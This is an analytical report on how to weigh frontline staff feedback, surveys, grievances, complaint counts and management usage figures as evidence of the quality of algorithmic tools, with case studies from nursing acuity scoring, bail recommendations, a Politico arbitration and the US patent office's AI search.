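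Whether staff override a tool can also depend on more than their judgement. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a period when bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. That fits the idea that judges follow recommendations partly because they can then share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge who follows a recommendation for that reason may privately disagree with it, and the records won't show the disagreement. The hotline's rule had a similar bias, since staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label but not to follow it. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score".

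### When a disagreement is informative

The hotline staff and the bail judges were experienced and knew things about their cases that the algorithms did not. Their results differ partly because the studies measure different things, but the work also differs in ways that affect how much weight a disagreement deserves.

Staff disagreement with a tool is most informative when it concerns an error that a person can see without making a forecast. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast diagnosis, where there is a truth that people can in principle know, with prediction, where anyone will often be wrong. People can be expected to notice that software has labelled a dog as a cat, but they are much less reliable at saying which defendant will come back to court. A radiologist who sees that a tumour outline includes the scalp is making a diagnosis in this sense, as is an examiner who finds that an AI search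 has returned documents about an unrelated invention. Hiring and bail decisions depend on forecasts, and overrides generally did badly in both studies.

Private information can help staff correct a tool's forecast, but only if it bears on the outcome and they give it the right weight. All bail judges have information that the algorithm lacks, and most of them seem to use it badly. A useful test of an objection is whether it names a specific fact that the tool did not have, such as the caseworker's point that the child with a score of 20 was already in custody. An investigator can confirm both the fact and that it was missing from the model's inputs. An objection such as "This family worries me" may be equally correct, but nobody can check it in advance, so its value depends on the worker's record.

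Whether workers can build up a record of being right depends on feedback. Nurses who dispute a staffing score find out by the end of the shift whether they were right. A judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes but never learns which detained defendants would have behaved. A hiring manager sees how the people she hired turn out but not the people she rejected. Years of work under those conditions can make people more confident without making them more accurate, which may be why senior staff at the Allegheny hotline overrode the tool more often without correcting more of its errors.

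Some of a worker's objections to a tool can be much better evidence than others. A patent examiner can see for herself whether search results are relevant, so she should probably be believed when she complains that they aren't. If she says that the search misses important documents, she needs examples to support the claim.

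## What surveys, grievances and complaint counts can show

A nurse who disputes one acuity score can name the patient, and a colleague can check the chart. A survey of thousands of nurses gives only the percentage who gave each answer, without identifying the patients, so it is hard to estimate how often the software was wrong.

National Nurses United surveyed its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half of the respondents said their employer used an algorithm to work out patients' acuity from their charts and predict the hours of nursing they would need. Of that half, 69% said their own assessments did not match the computed score, a figure that articles about AI in nursing often repeat. The 69% amounts to roughly 800 nurses, or a little over a third of all respondents.

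Some of the survey's other results come from much smaller groups. Around 12% of nurses said software generated their shift handovers, and 48% of those, about 130 people, said the handovers did not match their assessment.

The union's press release doesn't include the response rate, the questionnaire or how the union recruited respondents. The missing wording matters most for the 69%, because "My assessment doesn't match the score" could mean that the two usually differ, often differ or differed once.

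Later accounts describe the survey in different ways. The Markup reported that two thirds of the nurses surveyed had "at some point" disagreed with a computer's prediction. This roughly doubles the number who disagreed, since the 69% figure applied only to nurses whose employers used acuity algorithms, but "at some point" also makes the disagreement sound rarer. *Digital Defense Toolkit* (Walker, 2025), an article in a nursing journal, describes the respondents as Californian, though the union is national, and reports that nearly a third could not alter automated acuity scores. In the press release, that figure (29%) applies to devices that capture images and sound to assess things like pain and wounds.

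The survey's questions about changing scores are the easiest to check. In hospitals that score patients' risk of complications or their readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the score. The software's settings determine whether a nurse can change a score, so nurses on the same ward should give the same answer. If they don't, some of them probably never learned how to change the score.

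### Counting patients instead of nurses

UCLA Health has checked its acuity tool every year since introducing it in 2021 by surveying nurses about individual patients, and has collected about 15,000 surveys. In the early 2024 round, the nurse's assessment did not match the tool's score in 174 of 1,467 surveys (11.9%). The mismatch rate was 13.9% in intensive care, 11.6% on medical, surgical and children's wards and 10.4% in perinatal care, although the last figure comes from only five mismatches.

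UCLA's 11.9% and the union's 69% come from surveys that measured different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that one side is exaggerating. UCLA's nurses ranked their patients from most to least difficult that day and copied down the tool's scores, so that the organisers could compare the two orders. A match therefore mainly shows that the tool put patients in the right order. UCLA wants the score to help charge nurses, who run each shift, share patients out fairly, and the right order helps a lot with that. The union complains that scores are too low across the board, which leaves too few nurses for the patients, and this could be true even if the tool ranks patients correctly.

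UCLA's method may also hide some disagreement, because the nurses had the tool's score available when they gave their own view, and it may have influenced some of them. The organisers could have avoided this by collecting the nurses' rankings before giving them the score.

A mismatch also does not prove that the tool was wrong. Reviewers traced some of UCLA's mismatches to late charting and other gaps in the record, but the hospital's article does not report how many mismatches had each cause or how often reviewers sided with the nurse. Reviewers did not return 62 of the 174 cases. The true error rate among the surveyed patients could be well below 11.9%, or above it if nurses and the tool often made the same mistake.

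After the first year, 98% of surveys matched. By 2024, the figure was 88%, so mismatches had become about six times as common. Ida Anderson, UCLA's director of adult critical care nursing, attributes this to nurses thinking of more things they need to document. She may be right, but a worse tool or a change in who took part would produce the same trend. If there were no more than three earlier rounds, they must have averaged about 4,500 surveys each, three times as many as in 2024. When participation falls that far, the nurses who still fill in the form may be the ones with something to report. UCLA could separate these explanations by having the same reviewers score a fixed set of old charts every year. Steady agreement with the tool on those charts would mean that nurses' expectations had not changed much, and the cause would more likely be newer patients, newer charting habits or the mix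 of respondents.

UCLA's own benchmark is 80%, and it has exceeded that every year. A tool that just met the benchmark would mismatch one patient in five, or on average one per shift for a nurse with five patients.

### From one patient in eight to most nurses

Even if both surveys had measured the same thing, their results could both be right. If 11.9% of patients are mismatches and each is independent of the others, a nurse who looks after five patients on a shift meets at least one mismatch on about 47% of shifts (1 − 0.881⁵). Over a week of three shifts and 15 patients, about 85% of nurses meet at least one.

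If a share *m* of patients are mismatches and a nurse sees *n* patients, the chance that she meets at least one mismatch is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. This chance approaches 100% as *n* grows, however good the tool is, unless it never disagrees with anyone. If every nurse were thinking of her last nine or ten patients, UCLA's rate would produce the union's 69%.

The table uses the formula in reverse to show what rate of mismatches would lead 69% of nurses to report at least one, depending on how far back they were thinking.

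| Period the nurses had in mind | Patients seen | Mismatch rate that gives 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Last shift | 5 | 21% |
| Last week | 15 | 7.5% |
| Last month | 60 | 1.9% |
| Last year (48 weeks) | 720 | 0.16% |

Nurses could therefore give the same answer about a poor tool or an excellent one. If the question doesn't specify a period, nobody can convert the share of nurses who gave that answer into an error rate.

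However, many of the union's respondents may well have meant more than "at least once". At UCLA's rate, 99.9% of nurses would see a mismatch within a month, yet 31% of the union's respondents with an acuity tool did not report that their assessments failed to match the tool's score. Some of them may never compare the two, but others were presumably describing what usually happens. If the nurses who reported a mismatch read the question the same way, they meant that the score is usually wrong, which is a far more serious complaint than The Markup's version suggests. The survey can't show how many of them meant that.

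The arithmetic also assumes that mismatches fall at random, but they probably cluster. A patient on continuous bladder irrigation may have too low a score for days, and the same nurse may look after him for three shifts running, so three mismatches reach one nurse instead of three nurses. In the extreme case, the same 12% of nurses would get all the mismatches. The weekly share of nurses who meet a mismatch could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 100%, and 85% is only the figure for random scatter. UCLA's rates were similar in intensive care and on ordinary wards, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to one kind of unit.

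A union could get a much more useful number by asking, "How many patients did you have on your last shift, and for how many was the score too low or too high?" If nurses counted each separately, the answers would give the rate of mismatches per patient and their direction. UCLA's article doesn't report the direction. If half the mismatched scores were too high and half too low, a ward's total might be about right, but if they were all too low, the next shift would be short of nurses.

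### Who answers, and how much that can matter

Better wording would not fix selection bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. A nurse whose ward was short-staffed last week because of a low score has more reason to open a union email about AI than one who has never thought about the score.

Extreme assumptions about the nurses who did not answer show how much this could matter. Castillo (2023), the union's executive director, told a US Senate forum that the union represented nearly 225,000 nurses. If the union invited them all, about 1% answered. Let *r* be the share who answered and *p* the share of those who reported a problem. The true share with the problem is between *rp*, if none of the nurses who did not answer had it, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if they all did. The gap between these bounds is 1 − *r*, the share who did not answer.

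Here *r* is about 1% and *p*, the share of all respondents who both had an acuity tool and said it did not match, is about 35%. The share among all members could therefore be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.3%. If the union invited only 10,000 nurses, the share among those 10,000 would be between 8% and 85%, and the survey would not bound the share among the rest.

The bounds of 0.4% and 99.3% are implausible as estimates of the true share, but they show that any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about the nurses who didn't answer, which it is better to state. Suppose that nurses who see mismatches are *k* times as likely to answer as nurses who don't. The odds of having seen a mismatch are then *k* times as high among respondents as among all nurses. Among respondents with an acuity tool, 69% reported a mismatch, which gives odds of 2.2 to 1.

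| How much likelier a nurse with mismatches is to answer | True share of nurses with mismatches |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 69% |
| Twice | 53% |
| 3 times | 43% |
| 5 times | 31% |
| 10 times | 18% |

The true share would be under half only if nurses with mismatches were more than 2.2 times as likely to answer as nurses without them. When only about 1% answer, response rates of about 1.5% in one group and 0.7% in the other would be enough. But even with a fivefold difference, nearly a third of nurses with acuity tools would still report that the score doesn't match. The survey is decent evidence that the complaint is common among the union's members, but very poor evidence that it is a majority view.

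A large number of respondents doesn't correct for bias in who chooses to answer. If the roughly 1,150 nurses with an acuity tool had been a random sample, their 69% would have a margin of error of less than three percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation in sampling. Ten times as many respondents with the same reasons for answering would shrink it without reducing the bias.

Some invitations seem likely to make selection bias worse. The Washington State Nurses Association's *There’s still time to complete survey on AI in the workplace* (2026) asks people to take a survey "to help the labor movement and policymakers" understand workers' experience with AI. People who don't want to help the labour movement will mostly not respond. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *2024 Survey of California Registered Nurses* (2026) reproduces its questionnaire and the emails, postcards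 and letters sent to nurses, and discusses the precision of its estimates, so readers can judge the survey for themselves.

Researchers can correct survey results for measurable differences between the people who respond and the whole workforce. *The relationship between the nurses' work environment and the quality*, a Slovenian study, surveyed the 270 nurses at work in the chosen departments, and 147 (54%) responded. Nurses with a bachelor's degree made up 63% of respondents but only 43% of the nursing workforce. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of nurses with degrees complain about a tool and 50% of the others do. The raw result would be 69%, but weighting each group by its share of the workforce would lower it to 63%. Researchers can't make the same correction for how angry nurses are about the software, because employers have no record of that for the whole workforce.

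### Newer surveys of nurses and AI

The Massachusetts Nurses Association, a separate union, selects its survey sample more carefully. According to its *Mass Nurses Warn of Declining Patient Care Quality* (2026), the polling firm Beacon Research drew nurses at random from the state licensing board's records and received 484 responses between 11 and 24 March 2026. Of the respondents, 53% were not members of the union. *Survey of the State of Nursing in Massachusetts* (Anderson and Tower-Richardi, 2024) describes an earlier round, in which the firm invited nurses by text message. The firm had by then run the survey 12 times since 2003.

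Random invitations keep the union from picking sympathetic nurses, but nurses still choose whether to reply, and the 2026 press release doesn't give a response rate. The survey's main advantage over the national one is that it runs every year. If roughly the same kind of nurse replies each time, the bias stays about the same and year-to-year changes are informative. According to the Worcester Business Journal's *Nursing survey calls attention to care quality, safety, AI concerns*, 38% of nurses said their facilities used AI, up from 18% the year before. Some of that rise may come from nurses noticing AI that was already there.

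The survey's reported findings on AI concern the conditions of its use more than its performance. Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Showdown* (2026) reports that eight in ten respondents had received no training in AI and that 81% feared legal responsibility if its advice harmed a patient. The lack of training matters when interpreting other feedback, because untrained nurses are likely to blame the software for some of their own mistakes. Fear of blame, one motive for filing objection forms, also appears to be widespread.

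McKinsey, which advises employers, got similar answers from a different sample. *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing* (2026) reports what 521 American frontline nurses thought would ease their concerns. The most common answers, at 54% each, were evidence that AI improves quality and patient safety, and protection of patients' data. Fewer chose more training (39%) or technical support (27%), which is some evidence against the idea that their doubts come mostly from unfamiliarity. However, a survey can show only that nurses want evidence that AI improves care, not whether it does.

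The level of trust a survey finds also depends on whom it reaches. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, from the website Nurse.org, reports that just 12% of nurses who did not use AI trusted it, a lower share than among those who did. The article notes that the gap could reflect good experiences or mere familiarity. It could also arise if sceptical nurses avoid AI where they can, leaving mostly nurses who trust it among the users. When management imposes a tool, staff can't opt out in this way, so users' opinions are a fairer sample of what the whole staff thinks.

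### What a grievance has to prove

The grievance process examines facts much more closely than a survey can, but those facts are often about something other than the tool's quality. The union typically files a written grievance naming the contract clause it says the employer broke, then takes it up through layers of management. If the two sides don't settle, a neutral arbitrator holds a hearing where each side presents documents and witnesses and can question the other side's witnesses. In a dispute about what the contract means, the union normally has to prove its case.

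An arbitrator decides whether the employer did something the contract forbids. Three recent American rulings, none about AI, show how narrow that question can be. At Transdev Services, a transport company, the contract promised the union ten days' notice of memos on new policies or procedures. The arbitrator ruled that a new supervisor's job was neither, so the company owed no notice, according to Bloomberg Law (2025). At a group of career colleges in Ohio, the contract did not specify which proof of a health screening employees had to provide, so the employer could insist on its own form, Bloomberg Law (2026) reports. Nurses at St. Louis University Hospital lost a claim for weekend pay on top of holiday pay after the hospital produced evidence that the two sides had discussed the change in bargaining and the union had not objected, according to Bloomberg Law.

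A grievance about an acuity tool would face the same obstacles. A hospital could argue that the tool is an update to the records system, not the "new technology" the contract covers. If the contract doesn't require accurate scores, a nurse could lose her grievance even after proving that her scores were wrong every day for a year.

An AI tool's accuracy is more likely to come up when the employer has punished someone, because the employer must then justify the punishment. For example, Williams (2026) reports that an arbitrator ordered The Washington Post to reinstate Karen Attiah, an opinion writer it had fired over social media posts, because the paper lacked sufficient cause. If a hospital disciplined a nurse for ignoring an alert, her union would presumably want to show that the alert was wrong, or that such alerts usually are.

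### The Politico ruling

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, won one of the first arbitration rulings in the United States about the effect of AI on people's work. They are not frontline staff in the way nurses or examiners are, and they did not operate the tools, but the tools drew on their articles and produced material published under their newsroom's name. The details come from their union, the NewsGuild, whose *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes a contract that requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI that materially changes people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

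Politico launched two products without taking these steps. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage. The other, Report-Builder, wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers and cited journalists' work. Before the hearing, the union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars, and that political actions were attributed to the wrong people, according to Talking Biz News. The arbitrator ruled that the company broke the contract on notice, bargaining and oversight. He also found factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports, and wrote that AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

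The finding on notice did not depend on whether the summaries were accurate. Accuracy came into the case because this contract required AI to meet the newsroom's editorial standards, so the errors were evidence of a breach. Few contracts for nurses or caseworkers could have an equivalent clause, since a hospital has no similar standards for an acuity score.

Even with that clause, the ruling does not measure how often the software made serious mistakes. A few are enough to prove a breach, and the union's account doesn't give the number of reports that contained one. The arbitrator also judged unedited AI text against a standard that human journalists meet with editors' help, so his finding applies as much to the company's decision to publish without editing as to the software. The software dates from 2024, which makes the ruling weak evidence about current systems.

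The process was also slow. The union filed its grievances in August 2024, and the ruling came on 26 November 2025. Months of negotiation followed before Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back the summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

Hospital unions have often fought over AI in bargaining instead, where nobody has to rule on whether a tool works. When Keck Medicine announced that it would adopt Clairvia, its nurses demanded to bargain and prepared to picket. Hwang reports that management then issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care a patient needs. The nurses gained the right to contradict Clairvia's score, but it remained unclear whether the score was any good.

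Grievance outcomes are close to worthless as evidence of a tool's quality. A union can win a grievance over a perfect tool because the employer skipped a deadline, or lose one over a dangerous tool because the contract doesn't cover the issue. The documents and testimony from the hearing can be much more useful than the outcome, because someone has had to defend them under questioning.

### Objection forms

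Nurses can file an assignment despite objection (ADO) form whenever they think an assignment is unsafe. They don't need to show a breach of contract, so the forms cover problems that grievances can't. The number of forms depends partly on the union. Guidance in National Nurses United's magazine urges nurses who object to a technology to "be sure to fill out an ADO form." The grounds it lists are a lack of validated competency, a threat to the patient's health and safety, and rigid, predefined electronic documentation. All of these can apply even if the software hasn't produced a wrong answer, and a sudden increase in forms may only reflect the publication of a new issue of the magazine.

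In Ontario, objection forms can lead to an inquiry into the substance of the complaint. The Ontario Nurses' Association's *Professional Responsibility Workload Report Form* (2020) has spaces for management's dated reply and for the recommendations of a joint hospital-union committee. If the manager's answer doesn't settle the matter, the form goes to that committee within 20 days, according to the London Health Sciences Centre's *Workload Report Form Guidelines And Tips On Its Use*. If the committee doesn't settle it either, the complaint goes to an Independent Assessment Committee, a panel of nursing experts.

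These panels investigate working conditions, not contract clauses. The Ontario Nurses' Association's *Nurse Staffing Report Finds RNs Are Unable to Provide Proper Patient Care* reports that one panel held a three-day hearing about a single unit at Rouge Valley Health System, found that nurses could not provide proper care there and made 50 recommendations. That dispute was about staffing, not software, and the account is the winning side's. But a similar panel could easily take up a complaint about an acuity tool, since its members would be competent to read the charts and judge how many nurses the shift had needed. The panels' recommendations are not binding, and the union had to call publicly on another hospital, Humber River, to carry out what a panel had recommended.

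The forms are most useful for their detail. The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *Ontario nurses raising alarm over high patient loads* draws on workload reports its reporters obtained under freedom of information law. In one, a nurse describes a night when two patients died, and records patients waiting in hallways, late medication and restrained patients who fell while trying to get out of bed. Her form gives an investigator a date, a ward and a list of events to compare with the hospital's records, though it can't establish why the two patients died. If nurses on the same ward also recorded the acuity score and their own estimate of the hours needed, someone could use the forms to adjudicate individual cases.

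### Complaints need a denominator

Emergency nurses at Humber River filed 200 workload forms over three years before they called for a panel, according to the Ontario Nurses' Association's *ONA Calls on Humber River Hospital to Improve Patient Care* (2013). The complaint covered emergency departments at two sites. With two shifts a day at each, there were about 4,400 shifts in that time, so nurses filed forms for fewer than one shift in 20. The forms were enough to set off an investigation, but they couldn't show whether the other shifts were fine or whether the nurses were too busy or too tired to write them up.

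Raw counts can mislead when the groups being compared differ in size. *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks* analysed reports that staff at eight Australian hospitals made about their colleagues' behaviour. Nurses made nearly six times as many reports involving a risk to patients as doctors did (273 and 47), but there are far more nurses than doctors, and nurses' rate per 100 staff was only about twice as high (3.47 and 1.6). Nurses also made about five times as many reports with no risk to patients as managers and administrators did (526 and 105), but the rates were almost the same (6.7 and 6.0 per 100).

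The number of people and cases exposed to an AI tool can change quickly. Suppose a hospital tries a tool on two wards and receives 40 complaints, then extends it to ten wards and receives 120. Complaints have tripled, but complaints per ward have fallen from 20 to 12. In Massachusetts, the share of nurses reporting AI at work doubled in a year, so one would expect complaints about AI to double even if the tools had not changed.

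The right denominator depends on the complaint. False alarms should be compared with the total number of alarms, and missed patients with the number of patients who deteriorated, which a hospital knows only afterwards. An institution that divides both by the number of staff, or by every patient in the building, will get a reassuringly small number. The denominator needs the same care when counting appeals by people whom a tool affects, such as older Australians who ask for a review of their care assessment.

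A complaint count of zero can be the most misleading. One example comes from the dispute over how long Kaiser Permanente's advice nurses may stay on a call. CalMatters, the news organisation that The Markup is now part of, asked California's health insurance regulator for patients' complaints about Kaiser's call times in 2024, and there were none. But a patient whose nurse ended a call early has no way of knowing that a time limit was the reason. If the advice was bad, he would complain about the advice, or about what happened later at the hospital. The nurses can't supply the missing evidence either, because they never learn what happened to the caller.

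### What patent examiners tell one another

Staff also complain in places where no institution counts the complaints. Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucratic Backchannel*, studied r/PatentExaminer, a Reddit forum with more than 11,000 members where US patent office staff discuss their jobs under pseudonyms. They collected posts from 2011 to 2025 and removed threads with very little text, which left 4,034. A language model summarised each thread, picked out a representative quotation and marked whether the thread was about AI. The researchers then read every thread marked as being about AI and kept 134, all from 2019 or later.

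The examiners' most direct complaint about performance was that the office's similarity search, which looks for earlier documents resembling an application, did not reliably find relevant ones. Some said they rarely used it for that reason. They also raised problems that a survey about AI would probably not have asked about. Users debated whether the office should fix its outages and slow technical support before spending money on AI. Others pointed out that errors in the software that turns scanned pages into text would likely carry over into any planned tools that relied on that text.

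The examiners had mixed views of AI. Before the office banned outside chatbots, some had tried them for searches and got misleading or invented results, while others found ChatGPT useful for writing better search queries. Users also proposed tools of their own, such as one to transcribe calls. Their criticism of the similarity search is more believable because they could tell good uses from bad ones.

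The examiners' comments were much less reliable when they couldn't see a tool at work. Several threads argued over whether the AI that routes applications to examiners had increased or reduced their workloads, and users developed their own explanations of how it worked, which Bateyko and colleagues call folk theories. The office could quickly settle the workload question from its own records. Job security also came up in many of the discussions, especially once the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce, and an examiner worried about being replaced by a tool may judge it harshly.

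The 134 threads are 3.3% of the total, but that only measures what people chose to talk about. Some users may not work for the patent office, and those who do may not be typical of examiners. The researchers found no thread that the model had wrongly marked as being about AI, but they had not yet checked for threads it had missed, and users may discuss an AI tool without calling it one. The true number is therefore probably higher. The researchers also note that they studied what examiners say, not what they do. The patent office's surveys of random samples of examiners better show how common an opinion is.

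Forum discussions can also affect official figures. In one thread, users recommended filing more technical support tickets to draw management's attention to problems. If ticket numbers then rose, a manager could not tell from the count alone whether the system had got worse or workers were following that advice.

An account that merges several people's experiences is harder to check than a detailed account of one event. Wells and Park open their inventory of nursing AI with Susan, a nurse who deals with at least eight AI tools in one night shift. They state that she is fictional and that her shift combines things that happened to real nurses. Her story shows how the tools might pile up on one person, but nobody can check how often that happens, because no hospital has a record of her shift. When a forum post describes a particular search that returned useless documents, an examiner can run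 the search again.

The examiners who rarely used the similarity search were also giving feedback. The office could have seen a fall in voluntary use in its own logs, without anyone filling in a form. Now that examiners have to run the search, the office can no longer see this in the logs.

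## Whether vendor and management figures measure performance better

Examiners at the US patent office complained online about its similarity search while their managers cited high usage figures. The office also surveys its examiners, and congressional auditors have reviewed both the usage figures and the examiners' feedback, which makes it possible to compare what managers counted with what staff reported about the same software.

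### What a patent search has to find

Patent examiners may allow a patent only if the invention is new and not an obvious step from what already exists, so they search earlier patents, patent applications and technical literature, known as the prior art. The search takes about 40% of their time, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. There are now more than 12 million American patents alone. The auditors held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners, and in most groups examiners said they often run out of time before they have searched thoroughly.

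The office has added two AI features to its search software. "More Like This" starts from a document the examiner has already found and lists similar ones. Similarity Search, which examiners have had since September 2022, starts from the application itself. It compares the application's text and classification codes with American and foreign patent documents and returns a ranked list, and examiners can give some passages or codes more weight. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*, a note from a law firm, points out that Similarity Search ignores drawings, which probably matters most for mechanical inventions.

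According to the US patent office's *New PE2E Search Tool Using AI Search Features* (2021), developers taught the "More Like This" feature to recognize similarity partly by using documents that examiners worldwide had cited. A model trained that way learns to find what examiners usually find. The office would gain most from a tool that finds what they miss, and a high score for agreement with past citations would not show that a tool does this.

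The same notice describes a test that could have answered the question. Starting in March 2020, a small group of examiners searched about 700 applications with an early version of the AI features while also searching them with the existing tools. The office used the data to improve the features. The notice does not report which search found the better documents.

### What the usage figures count

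By September 2023 examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with the AI features, according to GAO. Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) quotes Greg Vidovich, then an acting deputy commissioner, as reporting almost 850,000 uses between March 2024 and February 2025. The article attributes that number to the whole search system, but it almost certainly covers only the AI features, because it comes to about 95 uses a year for each of the office's 8,944 examiners, who search as a routine part of their job. An examiner issues about 140 office actions (formal decisions on an application) a year, so even in a year of record use examiners averaged less than one AI search per action.

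GAO criticized the office for counting how often examiners opened the tools and how many requests they made without assessing whether the tools helped them find more appropriate prior art.

The chief information officer's claim that 30% of references come from Similarity Search sounds closer to a measure of quality. The public source is a second-hand account in a law firm's note in the National Law Review, which doesn't specify what the 30% is a share of. It could be all the documents examiners cited, or only those cited in applications where somebody ran the tool. It is also unclear whether a document counts if an ordinary keyword search would have found it too. Suppose examiners cite 100 documents, 30 of which were on the AI tool's list, and keyword searches would have found 25 of those 30 anyway. The tool would be credited with 30% of the references, but only 5% would be documents that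 keyword searches would have missed.

Some of the documents are the main grounds for rejecting a claim, and others are only recorded as background. According to the National Law Review's note, nobody outside the office knows how often the tool finds the main references. The 30% would be an excellent result if it were mostly main references that examiners would otherwise have missed, but the office has not published the breakdown that would show this.

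### What examiners told their own office

The office surveys a random sample of examiners twice a year about their tools, training and support. GAO reports that examiners in the fiscal 2023 surveys thought the available AI tools "prolong examination time and are not yet useful". GAO gives no percentage and is probably summarising written comments, because the published results for the second half of that year contain no question about AI.

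The office's own summary of those comments is more positive. According to USPTO's *Internal Quality Survey fiscal year 2023, quarter 4 (FY23Q4) key findings* (2023), examiners were eager to hear about plans for AI and hopeful that it would improve quality and productivity. Both accounts may well be right, since people can dislike their current tools and look forward to better ones. If so, the complaint is unlikely to come from general hostility to AI.

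The surveys do include a direct question about search tools in general. The table shows the share of examiners who were satisfied or very satisfied with each type of tool. The July to September figures come from the 2023 summary and from USPTO's *Internal Quality Survey FY24Q4 Key Findings* (2024). The January to March figures are calculated from the changes reported in the two documents.

| Type of tool | Jan–Mar 2023 | Jul–Sep 2023 | Jan–Mar 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 |
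|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 73% | 58% | 40% | 46% |
| Writing office actions | 74% | 71% | 45% | 57% |
| Viewing applications | 73% | 69% | 55% | 58% |
| Other electronic resources | 64% | 62% | 54% | 58% |

In early 2024, 46% of examiners were dissatisfied with their search tools. By the summer, dissatisfaction had dropped to 36% and satisfaction had risen six points to 46%. The office did not find the rise in satisfaction statistically significant.

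The other rows are evidence against blaming the AI features for the slump. Between the second and third surveys, satisfaction with the software for writing office actions fell by 26 points, more than satisfaction with search did. Something was going wrong with the office's systems in general. Examiners had already written in 2023 about outages that left several programs not working or very slow, and one told GAO's focus group that the search system "breaks down in one way or another" every time. Satisfaction with search had fallen earlier, from 73% to 58%, while satisfaction with the other tools hardly changed. That points to a problem with search in particular, but the cause could as easily be unreliable software as poor AI results, and Similarity Search was already in use when 73% were satisfied.

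The office invited a random sample of 815 examiners each time, but those who replied may not be a random subset. If all of them had answered, a six-point change would normally be statistically significant, so many probably didn't. A question about the AI features alone would have made the survey direct evidence about them.

### Quality reviews that could not have detected an improvement

An office would need a sound measure of examiners' work to show that AI search improved it. GAO found serious faults in the measure supervisors use to rate individual examiners.

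A supervisor reviews at least eight of an examiner's office actions a year for clear errors. The supervisor doesn't have to pick them at random, and one examiner told GAO that examiners in their unit choose which actions to submit. The supervisor can also coach the examiner on an error instead of counting it in the rating, and five errors in one action count as one.

The office calculates an examiner's error rate by dividing the number of reviews that found an error by all the actions the examiner issued that year, including those nobody reviewed. An examiner who fails all eight reviews and issues 140 actions has an error rate of 8/140, or 5.7%, which is within the 6.49% limit for a satisfactory rating. The correct denominator is the number of reviews, which would make the rate 100%. In fiscal 2023, about 84% of examiners had one of the top two quality ratings, which leaves little room for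 any tool to show a benefit.

The office gets a better measure from its quality assurance staff, who work separately from the examining units and review about 12,000 randomly selected actions a year. The share with at least one legal fault fell from 22.5% in fiscal 2020 to 16.5% in fiscal 2023. In its reply to GAO, the office credits this mainly to giving examiners more time. But it also introduced AI search and a new system for appraising examiners during the same period, so the effect of each change can't be determined from the trend. GAO noted that the office had not used these reviews to work out the effect of changes to prior-art search.

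Even this measure needs checking, both for faults that reviewers reported wrongly and for faults they missed. The office rechecks some of the reviews for consistency, and GAO recommended that the rechecked sample include an appropriate number of reviews that had found no fault. Rechecking only the reviews that found faults can clear wrongly criticised examiners but cannot catch missed faults, so it can only lower the published error rate.

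The office accepted GAO's recommendation to evaluate its initiatives properly, but said it already did so. It also argued that many of its "pilot programs" were really small trials "with known benefits". In January 2026, GAO still listed all eight of its recommendations as open.

### Applications sent to the wrong examiners

Examiners' complaints about how the office assigns applications held up better when someone checked them. Since October 2020 an algorithm has compared the classification codes on each application with the codes on applications each examiner has handled before. It also considers factors such as the application's age. GAO describes it as a matching procedure, not machine learning. In an early 2023 survey, examiners called the system "broken", "ineffective" and "completely wrong", and said it sent them inventions outside their expertise.

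The inspector general of the Commerce Department, which oversees the patent office, investigated separately and reported in 2023 that the office had not designed or carried out the new routing effectively. The office agreed with the recommendations and had completed two of the seven by October 2023. Examiners were right that something was badly wrong, and the investigation traced the problem to the design, which they could not have seen from their own work.

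The examiners might have complained anyway. In a GAO survey published in 2016, four years before the algorithm arrived, 75% of examiners had come across misclassified applications. The complaint alone couldn't show that the new system was worse than the old one.

A count of the applications that examiners asked to pass on would not have shown the routing errors either. Examiners said that getting an application reassigned took so long that they often kept it and examined technology they did not know, so a low number of transfers would have looked like accurate routing.

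Misclassification can also affect later searches, because a misclassified patent stays in the wrong category after the office grants it, and Similarity Search uses classification codes as part of its input. Some complaints about AI search results may therefore reflect problems with the records more than with the model.

### Compulsory searches and a pilot that few joined

In August 2025, the USPTO stressed that examiners could decide for themselves whether to use the results of Similarity Search. On 24 October, a memo made the search compulsory. By then, examiners had lost one formal way to object, because an executive order of 28 August had effectively disbanded their union, as Loeb & Loeb's *White House Executive Order Disbands Patent Examiners’ Union* (2025) explains. On the day of the memo, that union and another union asked a federal court for an injunction while they challenged the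 loss of bargaining rights, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

The rule makes usage a poor measure of performance, but it also produces better data. According to Hanlon, the record of each search must include the query and every document it returned. The office can now count how often the documents that examiners use to reject claims appear on the AI tool's list, and how high they rank. Examiners may cite documents from the list just because it is in front of them, so a fair test would have some examiners finish their own search before they see the list.

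Outsiders can also compare the tools themselves. In a comment on IPWatchdog's *USPTO Will Launch Pilot to Evaluate Results of New AI Search Tool* (2025), an anonymous commenter writing as an examiner claimed that a Google Patents search gives results "twice as good" as the internal tool's. The commenter may not be an examiner. But they added that search notes since July 2025 include the similarity search, so anyone could run the same applications through Google Patents and compare the results.

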